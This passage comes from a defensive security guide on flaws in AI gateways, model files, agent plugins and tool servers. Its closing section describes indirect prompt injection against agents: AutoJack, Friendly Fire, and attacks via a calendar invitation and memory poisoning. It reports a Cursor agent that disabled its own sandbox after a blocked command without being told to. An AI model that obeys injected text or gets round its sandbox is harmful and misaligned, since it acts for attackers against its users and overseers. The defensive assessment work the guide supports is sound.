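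Server-side request forgery makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server usually sits inside the company's network, where other machines trust it, and it may attach credentials to its requests. Check Point's second LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-59823, lets an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests, which exposes the provider keys. On a cloud machine, an attacker can sometimes use the same kind of flaw to reach the cloud provider's identity service, one of the targets in Hammouchi and Lenzini's inventory.

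Unsafe deserialisation, the problem with the pickle files described earlier, can also affect data received over a network. Deserialisation turns bytes back into working objects, and if this can trigger code, whoever wrote the bytes decides what runs. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) describes a recent case outside AI, in an abandoned library for ASP.NET websites. The library rebuilt objects from a submitted form without checking that the data was genuine. It did this before the website's own code ran, so an attacker needed no login. An inference server that spreads one model over several machines has to pass data between them, so an assessor should ask what format the data is in and who else can connect.

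The last recurring type of flaw affects rented hardware. A cloud provider may put several customers on one machine with graphics processors (GPUs) and separate them with containers, which share the machine's operating system. A privileged program on the host gives each container access to the GPU. A customer who can influence that program may be able to run code on the host, and from there read other customers' models and data. CVE-2025-23266, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, is one such flaw. The shop cannot patch a host that its provider runs, but it can ask whether other customers share the machine that holds its sorting model, and how soon the provider installs NVIDIA's fixes.

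Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026 (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). More than 1,500 of them date from 2026, and half of those are in orchestration frameworks. Inference and serving software, a category in which Google includes LiteLLM, had 212 flaws. Nearly a quarter of those 212 came from missing authentication or server-side request forgery, so a team with little time could look for those two first.

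### Flaws that attackers have used

Google found confirmed attacks on only a handful of the AI-related flaws. The rate is similarly low for software of all kinds, at one in 431 flaws disclosed in 2026. A team that treats every flaw as equally urgent will spend most of its time on flaws that no attacker is known to have exploited.

The usual way to find the exceptions is to check the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. ENTER.CO's *Ataques con agentes de IA* lists the catalog's three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. A flaw without a CVE number, like the one in OpenCode, could not appear there even if attackers were using it.

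Dated reports of CISA's additions up to 25 November 2026 include these six entries for AI software or its foundations:

| Added in 2026 | Software | Flaw | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in |
| June | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | Run commands on the gateway's machine |
| 5 August | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | Run code without logging in, on default settings |
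| 2 September | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | Open a session with the gateway's tools using a made-up token |
| 2 September | Starlette | CVE-2026-48710 | Get past login checks that depend on the address requested |
| 23 November | MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968 | Run code by supplying a crafted file location |

Six is a minimum, though it slightly overstates the number of generative AI components because it includes MONAI Label, a medical imaging tool. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026) reports that the MONAI Label flaw scores 9.8 and affects versions before 0.8.6. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* records that Langflow was in CISA's catalog before 2026.

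Published counts differ because they use different definitions of AI software. Callahan counts three AI entries in the 2 September batch by including JFrog Artifactory, a store for software packages that both AI teams and others use. Kestra, a workflow platform in the same batch, could equally be included, since Microsoft found attackers breaking into it alongside LiteLLM. The count could therefore be two, three or four. Callahan's list of the seven entries also differs from the one in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Callahan lists two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, where eSecurity Planet lists one in Switchvox and a second in SonicWall.

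CISA publishes its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* as a downloadable file that lists the vendor and product of each flaw, and recommends using it as one input when deciding what to fix first. It is better for the shop to work from this file, because it needs to know which entries match its own software list, not how many involve AI. The Artifactory flaw, for example, matters if the shop runs Artifactory.

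The evidence about what attackers did varies from one flaw to the next. Attackers who exploited Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 harvested credentials and database keys connected to AI systems, according to an expert quoted in SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. For LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271, Google describes takeover of the host and theft of API credentials. Vulners' *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* reports that attackers can use the flaw as part of an exploit chain to run code without logging in. When CISA listed the second Langflow flaw in August, no details were available about how attackers were using it, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026).

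On 26 August, Microsoft described compromises involving LiteLLM, Kestra and the retrieval framework RAGFlow. The intruders stole credentials, set up ways to regain access, and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. A day later, Wiz reported on 90 days of attacks against its decoys. Wiz's findings show that attackers are trying to compromise such systems, but Microsoft's cases are better evidence that they succeed.

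Severity scores would have been a poor guide to this list. A team that patched only high and critical flaws would not have patched the Starlette flaw, which scores 6.5, a medium rating. Callahan notes that researchers consider that score far too low.

### Check Point's LiteLLM findings and the OpenCode breach

The two LiteLLM flaws that Check Point found differ from those in the table. Its researchers demonstrated them, reported them privately, and published on 13 October, after LiteLLM had released a fix. Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions no attacks. The shop should still fix them soon, because anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could take its provider keys. Upgrading to LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later closes both flaws and the one that CISA listed in September.

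Three days after Check Point published its findings, the OpenCode Console breach showed what can happen when an attacker reaches a store of keys like this. Like a gateway, Console uses a team's stored keys on its members' behalf, so individual developers never handle them. OpenCode said the intrusion affected 1.4% of Console users, a subset of those who had linked outside providers.

Some affected users soon saw charges they had not made. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises reporting by TechCrunch, reports charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned credits to its customers. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, in which intruders use models' answers to train another model. Some experts doubted this because nobody has shown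 what the stolen keys were for.

OpenCode has not disclosed how the attackers got in, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), so the breach can't be used to judge which type of flaw is most dangerous. It does show that one intrusion into a shared store of keys can harm customers at three providers at once, even if their only mistake was leaving keys in a service they may have stopped using.

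Safeguard, a supply-chain security firm, advised OpenCode's users to start replacing their keys by listing every key that anyone had ever stored in the workspace, including those added by other administrators. They should then create new keys, move all their programs over, revoke the old keys and test that the providers reject them. This order avoids an outage, but the old keys keep working while the programs are being moved. If someone is already spending the shop's money, the shop may do better to revoke the old keys first and let the assistant go down for an hour.

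### How much time a team has

The first Langflow flaw of 2026 has the best-documented timeline. It was disclosed on 17 March. Attacks began within 20 hours, and the security company Sysdig recorded them on its decoys on 18 March. No working attack code was public at the time, so the attackers had to build theirs from the advisory. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it.

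The first attack came 20 hours after disclosure, the KEV listing came after 8 days, and the government's deadline fell after 22 days. A team that waited for the listing would have been open to attack for about 7 days before it started work, and one that used all the time the government allowed would have been open for about 21. The KEV catalog lists vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited, so a team with an exposed server needs to act on the vendor's advisory.

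Attacks on Langflow began unusually soon after disclosure. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports VulnCheck figures for the first half of 2026. Half of first confirmed attacks came within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier, and about 200 flaws were attacked within a month. Teams still have weeks to respond to flaws in most software, but they cannot know in advance which flaws will be attacked sooner.

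Google's report of 16 November 2026, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, offers one explanation for the shrinking interval. Anyone can look for the flaw a patch repairs by comparing the code before and after, but this used to take an expert a good deal of time. Google found a server on which an attacker's software, called exploit_agent, used language models to compare versions of popular web applications, write attacks and launch them with no person involved, according to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026). In a separate campaign in August, attackers using language models were attacking PaperCut on a mass scale four days after disclosure. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent* describes another case from Google's report, in which a security researcher used AI to produce a working attack within one day.

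These cases show that rapid attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Google has not established how many victims exploit_agent had, or whether the stolen data on the server came from its attacks. Much of the attack code that language models write does not work, and automated attacks often leave conspicuous traces. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) describes a VulnCheck analysis that found flaws discovered with AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others.

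### The three-day deadlines

CISA changed its deadlines on 10 June 2026 with a new order to federal civilian agencies, Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the urgency of a repair by four yes-or-no questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

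CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE number, and each agency answers the first for itself. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists five outcomes for the 16 possible combinations of answers. Depending on the outcome, the agency must fix the flaw at the next major upgrade, within 60 days, within 14 days, within three days, or within three days with a forensic investigation. According to Tenable, a security company, the strictest outcome applies whenever the flaw is in the catalog and gives an attacker total control, even if the system is not exposed to the public.

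Taking a system off the internet can give an agency more time to fix some flaws, as InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* points out, though not the worst ones.

A three-day deadline from CISA for the March Langflow flaw would have fallen on 28 March instead of 8 April, cutting the total from 22 days to 11. Eight of those 11 days came before CISA listed the flaw, so no deadline that starts at listing could have shortened them. CISA listed the next Langflow flaw on 5 August and required repairs by 7 August, but Langflow had released the fix in July.

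In the September batch, fixes for Kestra, Artifactory, Switchvox and the two SonicWall flaws were due in three days, while those for LiteLLM and Starlette were due in 14, on 16 September. If Tenable's account of the rule is right, CISA must have judged that the LiteLLM and Starlette flaws give only partial control. This may well be correct for the gateway itself, but the question covers only the vulnerable system, not whatever it can reach. If the shop has connected its order tool to the gateway, an attacker who opens a tool session there might control very little of the gateway and still be able to change any order in the database. The shop should give itself three days to fix that flaw, even though a federal agency had two weeks.

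The directive does not bind private companies or apply directly to federal contractors, although CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those who run their systems (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation. The four questions are useful to a company of any size, provided it also asks what the component can reach.

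### The first day

When a vendor announces a serious flaw in an exposed component, a team should not spend the first day deciding how urgent it is. The Langflow attackers needed only 20 hours, and a team that already has the list from step 1 can do most of the useful work in less time than that.

The first step is to close the exposure, which does not require a patch. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) recommends doing this before the patch arrives, though Qualys sells software for doing so. The shop can disconnect the trial Langflow machine from the network at once, since nobody depends on it. The assistant stops without the gateway, so the engineers can instead set the firewall to accept connections only from the application and the other components that call the gateway. This keeps the assistant running while they prepare the upgrade.

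Before they upgrade, they should save the logs and a snapshot of the machine, because installing a new version can destroy evidence of an earlier attack. A patch closes the way in but does not remove an attacker who is already inside, so the directive requires agencies in certain cases to check for an earlier intrusion. If the gateway was open to the internet after the disclosure and the logs cannot rule out an intrusion, the shop should, on the same day, replace all the credentials stored on it. This takes a few hours, but without it the shop would be relying on keys that an attacker may have.

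Sometimes the developers never release a patch. Those of the ASP.NET library mentioned above abandoned it years ago, and its users were advised to replace it. If an AI tool were abandoned, the shop would have to disconnect it and find another. The field is so young that the abandoned tool may be only a year or two old.

Restrictive settings can also block attacks on a flaw that the team has not yet patched. The Hacker News describes an attacker who directed an AI agent at exposed systems and tried to exploit the March Langflow flaw, but the target's restrictive configuration blocked the attempt. The agent then searched for other flaws, including some in the workflow tool n8n.

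The shop should name a person on each shift who can disconnect a component without asking first. If only the head of engineering can order the assistant offline, and the advisory comes out on a Friday evening, the 20 hours may pass before anyone makes a decision.

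## Checking models, datasets, packages and tools made by others

Patching does not protect a server from a harmful file that its owner loads. Suppose the shop wants to replace its sorting model with a better one from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. An engineer will download the model and a dataset to test it on, install a few packages, and add a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts) to the coding agent. A carrier has also offered a remote tool server for tracking parcels. People outside the company wrote all of these, and any of them could run code on the shop's machines.

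### How a data file can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a list of small instructions for rebuilding it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the risky instructions by whether they import a Python function or class, call it, or alter an existing object. Harmless models use these instructions too, for example to import the function that creates an array and call it with the array's dimensions. But the file's author can name almost any function installed on the machine, including one that runs operating-system commands. Python follows the instructions while it loads the file, so any such command runs before anyone can test the model.

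A dataset may come with a loading script, a short program that downloads and arranges the records. The dataset library runs this script on the user's machine. If the script fetches more code from the internet, reviewing it does not show everything that will run. Attackers have used a malicious dataset against Hugging Face.

Templates are easier to overlook. Many language models come with a template that arranges a conversation into the format the model requires, and other configuration files can contain templates too. The program that fills in a template evaluates the expressions inside it. Unless the program restricts those expressions, the template's author can run code as soon as the program reads the configuration.

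Safetensors and GGUF are safer formats because they allow only predefined fields, such as the names, dimensions and values of the model's weights, and have no instruction for calling a function. But they protect only against code hidden in the weights file. The same repository may contain Python code that the model needs, and some loading libraries have an option to run it.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, an engineer can use a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the main framework for such models, offers one through its weights_only option. PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a crafted file run code even with the option switched on. Developers had thought the option safe until PyTorch disclosed the flaw. The option is only worth relying on in version 2.6.0 or later.

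Restricted loaders also reject harmless models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that PickleBall, a research loader that works out an approved list for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious models in its test collection but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the rejected models belonged to YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. An engineer who needs one of these models is likely to switch the protection off.

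Avoiding pickle altogether is usually easier. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The shop can therefore refuse pickle files and still have plenty of models to choose from.

### Malicious models on public repositories

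Ali and Case built a detector called ModelShield, which loads and runs each model while recording its requests to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. All 41 were among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 Hugging Face models and found 105 more, or about one in 2,100.

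They describe only four of these 146 models as real-world malware. Some of the others may be tests, since security researchers also upload models that run code to show that it can be done. The chance that a randomly chosen model contains a serious attack is therefore probably much lower than one in 2,000, but people don't choose models at random, and attackers imitate the popular ones.

One of the four, uploaded on 27 March, opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. Its page described it as a Qwen2 language model, whose weights should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 kB. It was downloaded 108 times in the three days before ModelShield flagged it, and all of Hugging Face's own scanners had missed it. Some of those downloads may have come from automated scanners, so the number of victims is unknown.

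Another looked like an adapter, a small file that adjusts an existing model. When loaded, it collected details of the machine and its environment variables, where programs often keep their keys, and sent them to outside servers.

### How well scanners find them

Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for suspicious function names. Ali and Case tested four of these and ModelShield on the PickleBall collection, and then on the 41 models they had found on Hugging Face:

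| Scanner | Malicious files found, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Found among the 41 from Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield itself found those 41 models. For a fairer test, Ali and Case ran the four other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together these flagged 565, of which only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of the eight. A company that used all four scanners would have had to examine about 70 harmless models for every malicious one.

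ModelShield missed 37 files in the PickleBall collection, but this is less worrying than it sounds. In 23 of them, the hidden code ran but did something harmless, such as printing a message. Nine needed Windows or packages that the test machine lacked, four were broken, and one contained no malicious code.

PickleScan is especially important because Hugging Face uses it. It found 94% of the malicious files in the published collection but only 56% of the new ones. Ali and Case explain that its list of dangerous functions omitted several that can open network connections, and that it could not read some compressed files. They also tried 29 published methods of evading scanners. All four file-reading scanners missed malicious pickle files compressed in any of five common ways with Joblib, a Python library for saving objects.

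The false alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless models a tester chooses. PickleScan flagged 6% of the harmless models in Ali and Case's test but 28.7% of the 959 in Qin and colleagues' larger collection. Qin and colleagues also inspected 21 popular models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use an ordinary Python function that is also useful to attackers.

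Fickling's results vary even more. Ali and Case say it could not read PyTorch's archives, which would explain its result of two out of 84. But Qin and colleagues found that it read nearly all their files and missed only 1.2% of the malicious ones. The two teams probably used different versions or settings. In both tests, Fickling flagged nearly every harmless model, so its alarms would be of little use to the shop.

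Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do without running the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the steps look like ordinary loading. It caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and raised an average of seven false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92. An attacker can also address text to the language model. DITTO caught the one such attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but they call these tests preliminary.

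A site may label a file safe even though none of its scanners could read it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious files in Skops, a format for a common machine-learning library. Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops. Engineers should check which scanners examined a file before trusting its label.

### Packages and agent add-ons

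Installing a package can run code before anyone uses the package, because many package managers let the publisher include an installation script. A company can get a malicious release from the usual address if someone has taken over the publisher's account or release process. Attackers compromised published packages of Nx, a tool for building software, in August 2025 and of LiteLLM in March 2026. The version checks described in the previous section would not have revealed that a new LiteLLM release came from an attacker.

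In 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks such packages, reports that a script ran before installation and collected credentials for GitHub and the three largest cloud providers. It also took the configuration files of AI tools such as Claude and sent everything to a domain that resembled a legitimate one. Bitwarden is not a generative AI component, but an engineer who installed the malicious version on the machine where they develop the support assistant could have had the assistant's keys stolen.

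Editor extensions carry the same risk because they run with the developer's access. According to the security company Pellera (2026), GitHub confirmed on 19 May 2026 that attackers had gained access to 3,800 of its internal repositories through a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for the VS Code editor. This attack was separate from the one on Nx's packages the year before.

People share add-ons for agents, called skills or plugins, through public stores. Attackers have put malicious skills on one store, ClawHub, and they can also take over a skill that already has users. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that the security researchers AIR found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. A skill contains instructions that the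 agent may obey, as well as any scripts, so a review has to cover both the text and the code.

AIR also tested how far a plugin could spread before anyone removed it, and its own plugin reached more than 26,000 agents. The number of installations is therefore poor evidence that an add-on is safe, since each new user may be relying on the judgement of earlier users.

### Tool servers that attack the program connecting to them

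A tool server can attack an agent's machine, although companies usually worry about what the agent might do to the server's data. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) explains how the OpenCode flaw mentioned in the previous section allowed such an attack.

A developer who adds a remote tool server to OpenCode may have to sign in to it through a web page. The server supplies the page's address, and OpenCode passes it to a helper package that opens the browser. On Windows, the helper put the address into a command for PowerShell, the system's command interpreter, without marking it as plain text. A malicious server could send an address containing a command, which would then run with the developer's access. The flaw also affected the Windows Subsystem for Linux, but not Macs or ordinary Linux machines.

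For the attack to work, the developer had to start the sign-in, not just have the server in the configuration. The server could be legitimate when the developer added it and become malicious later, if an attacker took it over or bought its domain after the owner let it lapse.

Pillar Security reported the flaw privately on 29 August and proposed a severity score of 9.8. Anomaly released the fix in version 1.18.33 and described the change as a code reorganisation. Its security policy places user-configured tool servers "outside our trust boundary". Pillar unsuccessfully asked Anomaly to reconsider and to request a CVE number, then published its findings on 19 October.

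Anomaly's position is reasonable for a local tool server, because starting one means running its program, so the user has already allowed it to run code. The position is much less convincing for a remote server, because a developer who agrees to use a parcel-tracking service has not agreed to let the carrier run programs on their laptop. An almost identical flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote tool servers, had also already received a CVE number, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025.

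Someone reported the browser helper's risk on Windows in 2023, and the helper's developers fixed it in a later version, but OpenCode kept using an older one. Checking that an address began with HTTPS would not have helped, because the malicious address was an ordinary HTTPS address. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Pillar advises developers to start the browser directly and never pass an address from outside through a command interpreter.

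Other companies have given similar answers about local tool servers. OX Security found that Anthropic's official software for MCP runs whatever command someone configures to start a local server, even if no server starts. Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because the user has to approve the change, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers could not all be expected to discover and handle the danger themselves. Its researchers had run commands on six live services with paying customers, which is strong evidence that some developers let outsiders supply the command.

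Once a developer approves a project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent starts the tool servers listed in the project's configuration. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* describes how a malicious change to the project can add a server to that list. The developer is not asked for approval again after switching to the changed version. Anthropic replied that the approval prompt does not protect against changes to a repository the developer already trusts.

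Without settling these arguments, the shop can read each vendor's security policy before adopting a tool and have its own engineers check whatever the vendor excludes. For OpenCode, this means vetting every remote server and confirming by hand that each Windows machine has version 1.18.33 or later.

### An acceptance procedure

Before anything from outside reaches a machine with credentials, the shop should have someone:

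1. Confirm the source, including who publishes the component now.
2. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
3. Record the exact version and install only that version.
4. Scan the files.
5. Load and use the component on an isolated machine that holds no credentials.

To catch imitations, the engineer should follow a link from the developer's own site and compare the file with its description, which would have exposed the 10.2 kB "language model" in a minute. A listing in a well-known store is weak evidence of safety. OX Security submitted a harmless test server to 11 marketplaces for tool servers and nine accepted it, according to Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). A good record is not conclusive either. Pellera describes a hacking group, Famous Chollima, that spent seven months building trust in its packages before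 it got malware into a cryptocurrency trading agent.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be harmful. Attackers who control the publisher's release process may be able to sign their own version, and a hostile publisher can sign a malicious file.

Pinning a component to the exact version the shop checked stops a later malicious release from replacing it. Pinning also has to cover the packages that the component installs, or an attacker can change one of those instead. It also preserves old flaws, as with OpenCode's outdated browser helper.

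Pinning a plugin to one version can fail if the agent doesn't check what it receives. Agents usually pin a plugin by its hash, a long string that identifies one exact version of the code. AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. For the first three, someone who controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch with the hash as its name and have the agent fetch that branch instead. GitHub forbids such names, but some other hosts allow them. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could reach a user who did nothing. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Help Net Security reported in September that Microsoft had not fixed Copilot and that Google was retiring Gemini CLI without a patch.

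The shop cannot pin a remote tool server, because the server's owner can change the program at any time. The shop can keep a copy of the tool names and descriptions it approved and block the server when they change, but this will not reveal a change in the code behind them.

Scanning takes seconds, and using more than one scanner is worthwhile because different scanners miss different files. The shop should decide in advance who will review the alarms. Many will be false, and if the person choosing the model can dismiss them alone, that person will soon get used to dismissing them all. A scanner for model files also cannot check whether a package's installation script or a remote server is safe.

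The engineer should load the component for the first time on a temporary machine with the same operating system and packages as the real one, but with no keys, customer records or route to the company's network. The engineer should watch for new processes, outgoing connections and attempts to read credential files. A model should also be run, because 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models did nothing until someone used them. For a tool server, the engineer should complete the sign-in and call each tool. These checks can be quick: ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds to load, run and assess a model.

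Code that waits for a certain date, input or machine can still pass this test, so a first load without suspicious activity does not justify giving the component more access than it needs afterwards.

This procedure conflicts with the fast patching recommended earlier. Waiting a few days before installing a new release gives others time to discover whether it is malicious, but it leaves the shop exposed if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. A sensible rule is to delay routine updates by a week and run urgent fixes through all five steps the same day. If the gateway's new version has not passed by evening, the engineers can keep the gateway behind the firewall overnight.

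## Testing whether untrusted text can make a model act for an attacker

The acceptance procedure catches files that run code when someone opens or uses them. A support ticket or documentation page runs no code, so it would pass, but a model with tools may still follow instructions an attacker has written in it. An assessor has to find out how often this happens in their own system and what the attacker could do as a result.

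### How a piece of text becomes an intrusion

Greshake, Fritz and colleagues gave an early statement of the problem in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a paper on compromising applications built around language models through indirect prompt injection. Such an attack has five steps:

1. The attacker puts text where the system will later read it, such as a ticket, a web page or a file in a code repository.
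2. The orchestration framework adds that text to the model's input, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request.
3. The model cannot reliably separate instructions from content, and writes a tool call that serves the attacker.
4. The software around the model checks the call against its rules and may ask a person to approve it.
5. The tool carries out the call with the user's or the company's permissions.

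In the shop, an attacker could file a ticket about a late parcel and write in it that the assistant should always perform an extra calculation. When another customer complains about a delay, the framework retrieves the ticket, the model includes the attacker's calculation in the program it writes, and the code worker runs that program. The attacker has only filled in a public form, but their code now runs under a cloud role that can read all the shop's storage.

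The attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose the framework retrieves the ticket in 20% of conversations about delays, the model obeys it in 5% of those, and the checks let half of the resulting calls through. The attack then succeeds in 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% of conversations about delays. At that rate, one ticket would lead to an average of five successful attacks in every 1,000 such conversations.

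### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Engineers who know SQL injection often assume that prompt injection is the same kind of flaw and will get the same kind of fix. The NCSC published David C's article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

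Parameterised queries solved SQL injection because databases already treat instructions and data differently, and the queries enforce that difference. Engineers have fixed other old flaws with similar structural changes. For example, some ARM processors tag areas of memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line in the same form and may act on either. Developers can make the attack less likely by training the model to favour the recruiter's request or by marking the CV as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

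David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf, but they can only reduce how often a model does so and how much damage follows. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

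### Demonstrated routes to running code

In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) published AutoJack, an attack on a development version of AutoGen Studio, its tool for prototyping agents. The attack needed an agent that could browse the web and ran on the same machine as AutoGen Studio. The attacker had to get the agent to open a web page, either by injecting text into something it read or by having a user submit the address. A script on the page then connected to AutoGen Studio and exploited three flaws:

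- AutoGen Studio trusted connections from its own machine, and the agent's browser was on that machine.
- The login check skipped the address used for tool servers.
- AutoGen Studio ran whatever command the connection supplied, on the assumption that it would start a tool server.

In Microsoft's test, the AutoJack attack opened the calculator under the developer's account. Prompt injection is only one way to begin the attack, and the remaining steps exploit ordinary software flaws. The model may behave correctly, since a user who asks for a summary of a page wants the agent to open it. A team that tested only whether the model obeyed hidden instructions could therefore miss AutoJack.

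The maintainers have fixed the flaws. Microsoft reports that the vulnerable code never reached PyPI, the public store of Python packages, citing its inspection of one release, 0.4.2.2. But in the same article, Microsoft attributes the skipped login check to the version on PyPI, so any installed copy of AutoGen Studio is worth checking.

In a July demonstration called Friendly Fire, injected text alone was enough to make a coding agent run an attacker's program. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates. According to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026), a note in the README, the introductory text file found in most repositories, recommended a script as a routine security check. The script started a hidden program disguised as the compiled form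 of a harmless file. When a user asked the agent to test the project's security, it read the note, treated the script as part of the job, and ran it.

Friendly Fire works on Claude Code and Codex only if the user has turned on a mode in which a classifier approves commands it rates as safe. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. According to The Hacker News, these newer models sometimes detected a mismatch between the program and the file it supposedly came from, but still ran the program. Both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 answered no when asked whether the library contained hidden instructions, so asking a model is not a useful test.

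Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person can tell what they are approving. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes an attack by the security company Forever Security on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A web page hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. The agent asked to run the command, and the user approved it by pressing Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

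At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Zenity used a calendar invitation to take full control of a PC through Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, this took about five seconds and was possible because Comet could write to local files. Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. Zenity also made Google's Gemini delete rented cloud machines through the Chrome browser, which shows that an attacker can stop systems without running code on the victim's computer.

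#### The four attacks of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped four other demonstrations from about ten days in July and argued that they share one flaw. As summarised in Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), none of them ran code on a host system, and they began in different ways:

- Manifold Security found that a rogue browser extension could forge a click and start tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.
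- Another team sent an email with false instructions, which an agent saved in its long-term memory and used later.
- Katie Paxton-Fear and colleagues showed that fewer than 10 malicious examples could make a model write vulnerable code.
- PromptArmor found that connectors to outside services often gain new functions without the user's control.

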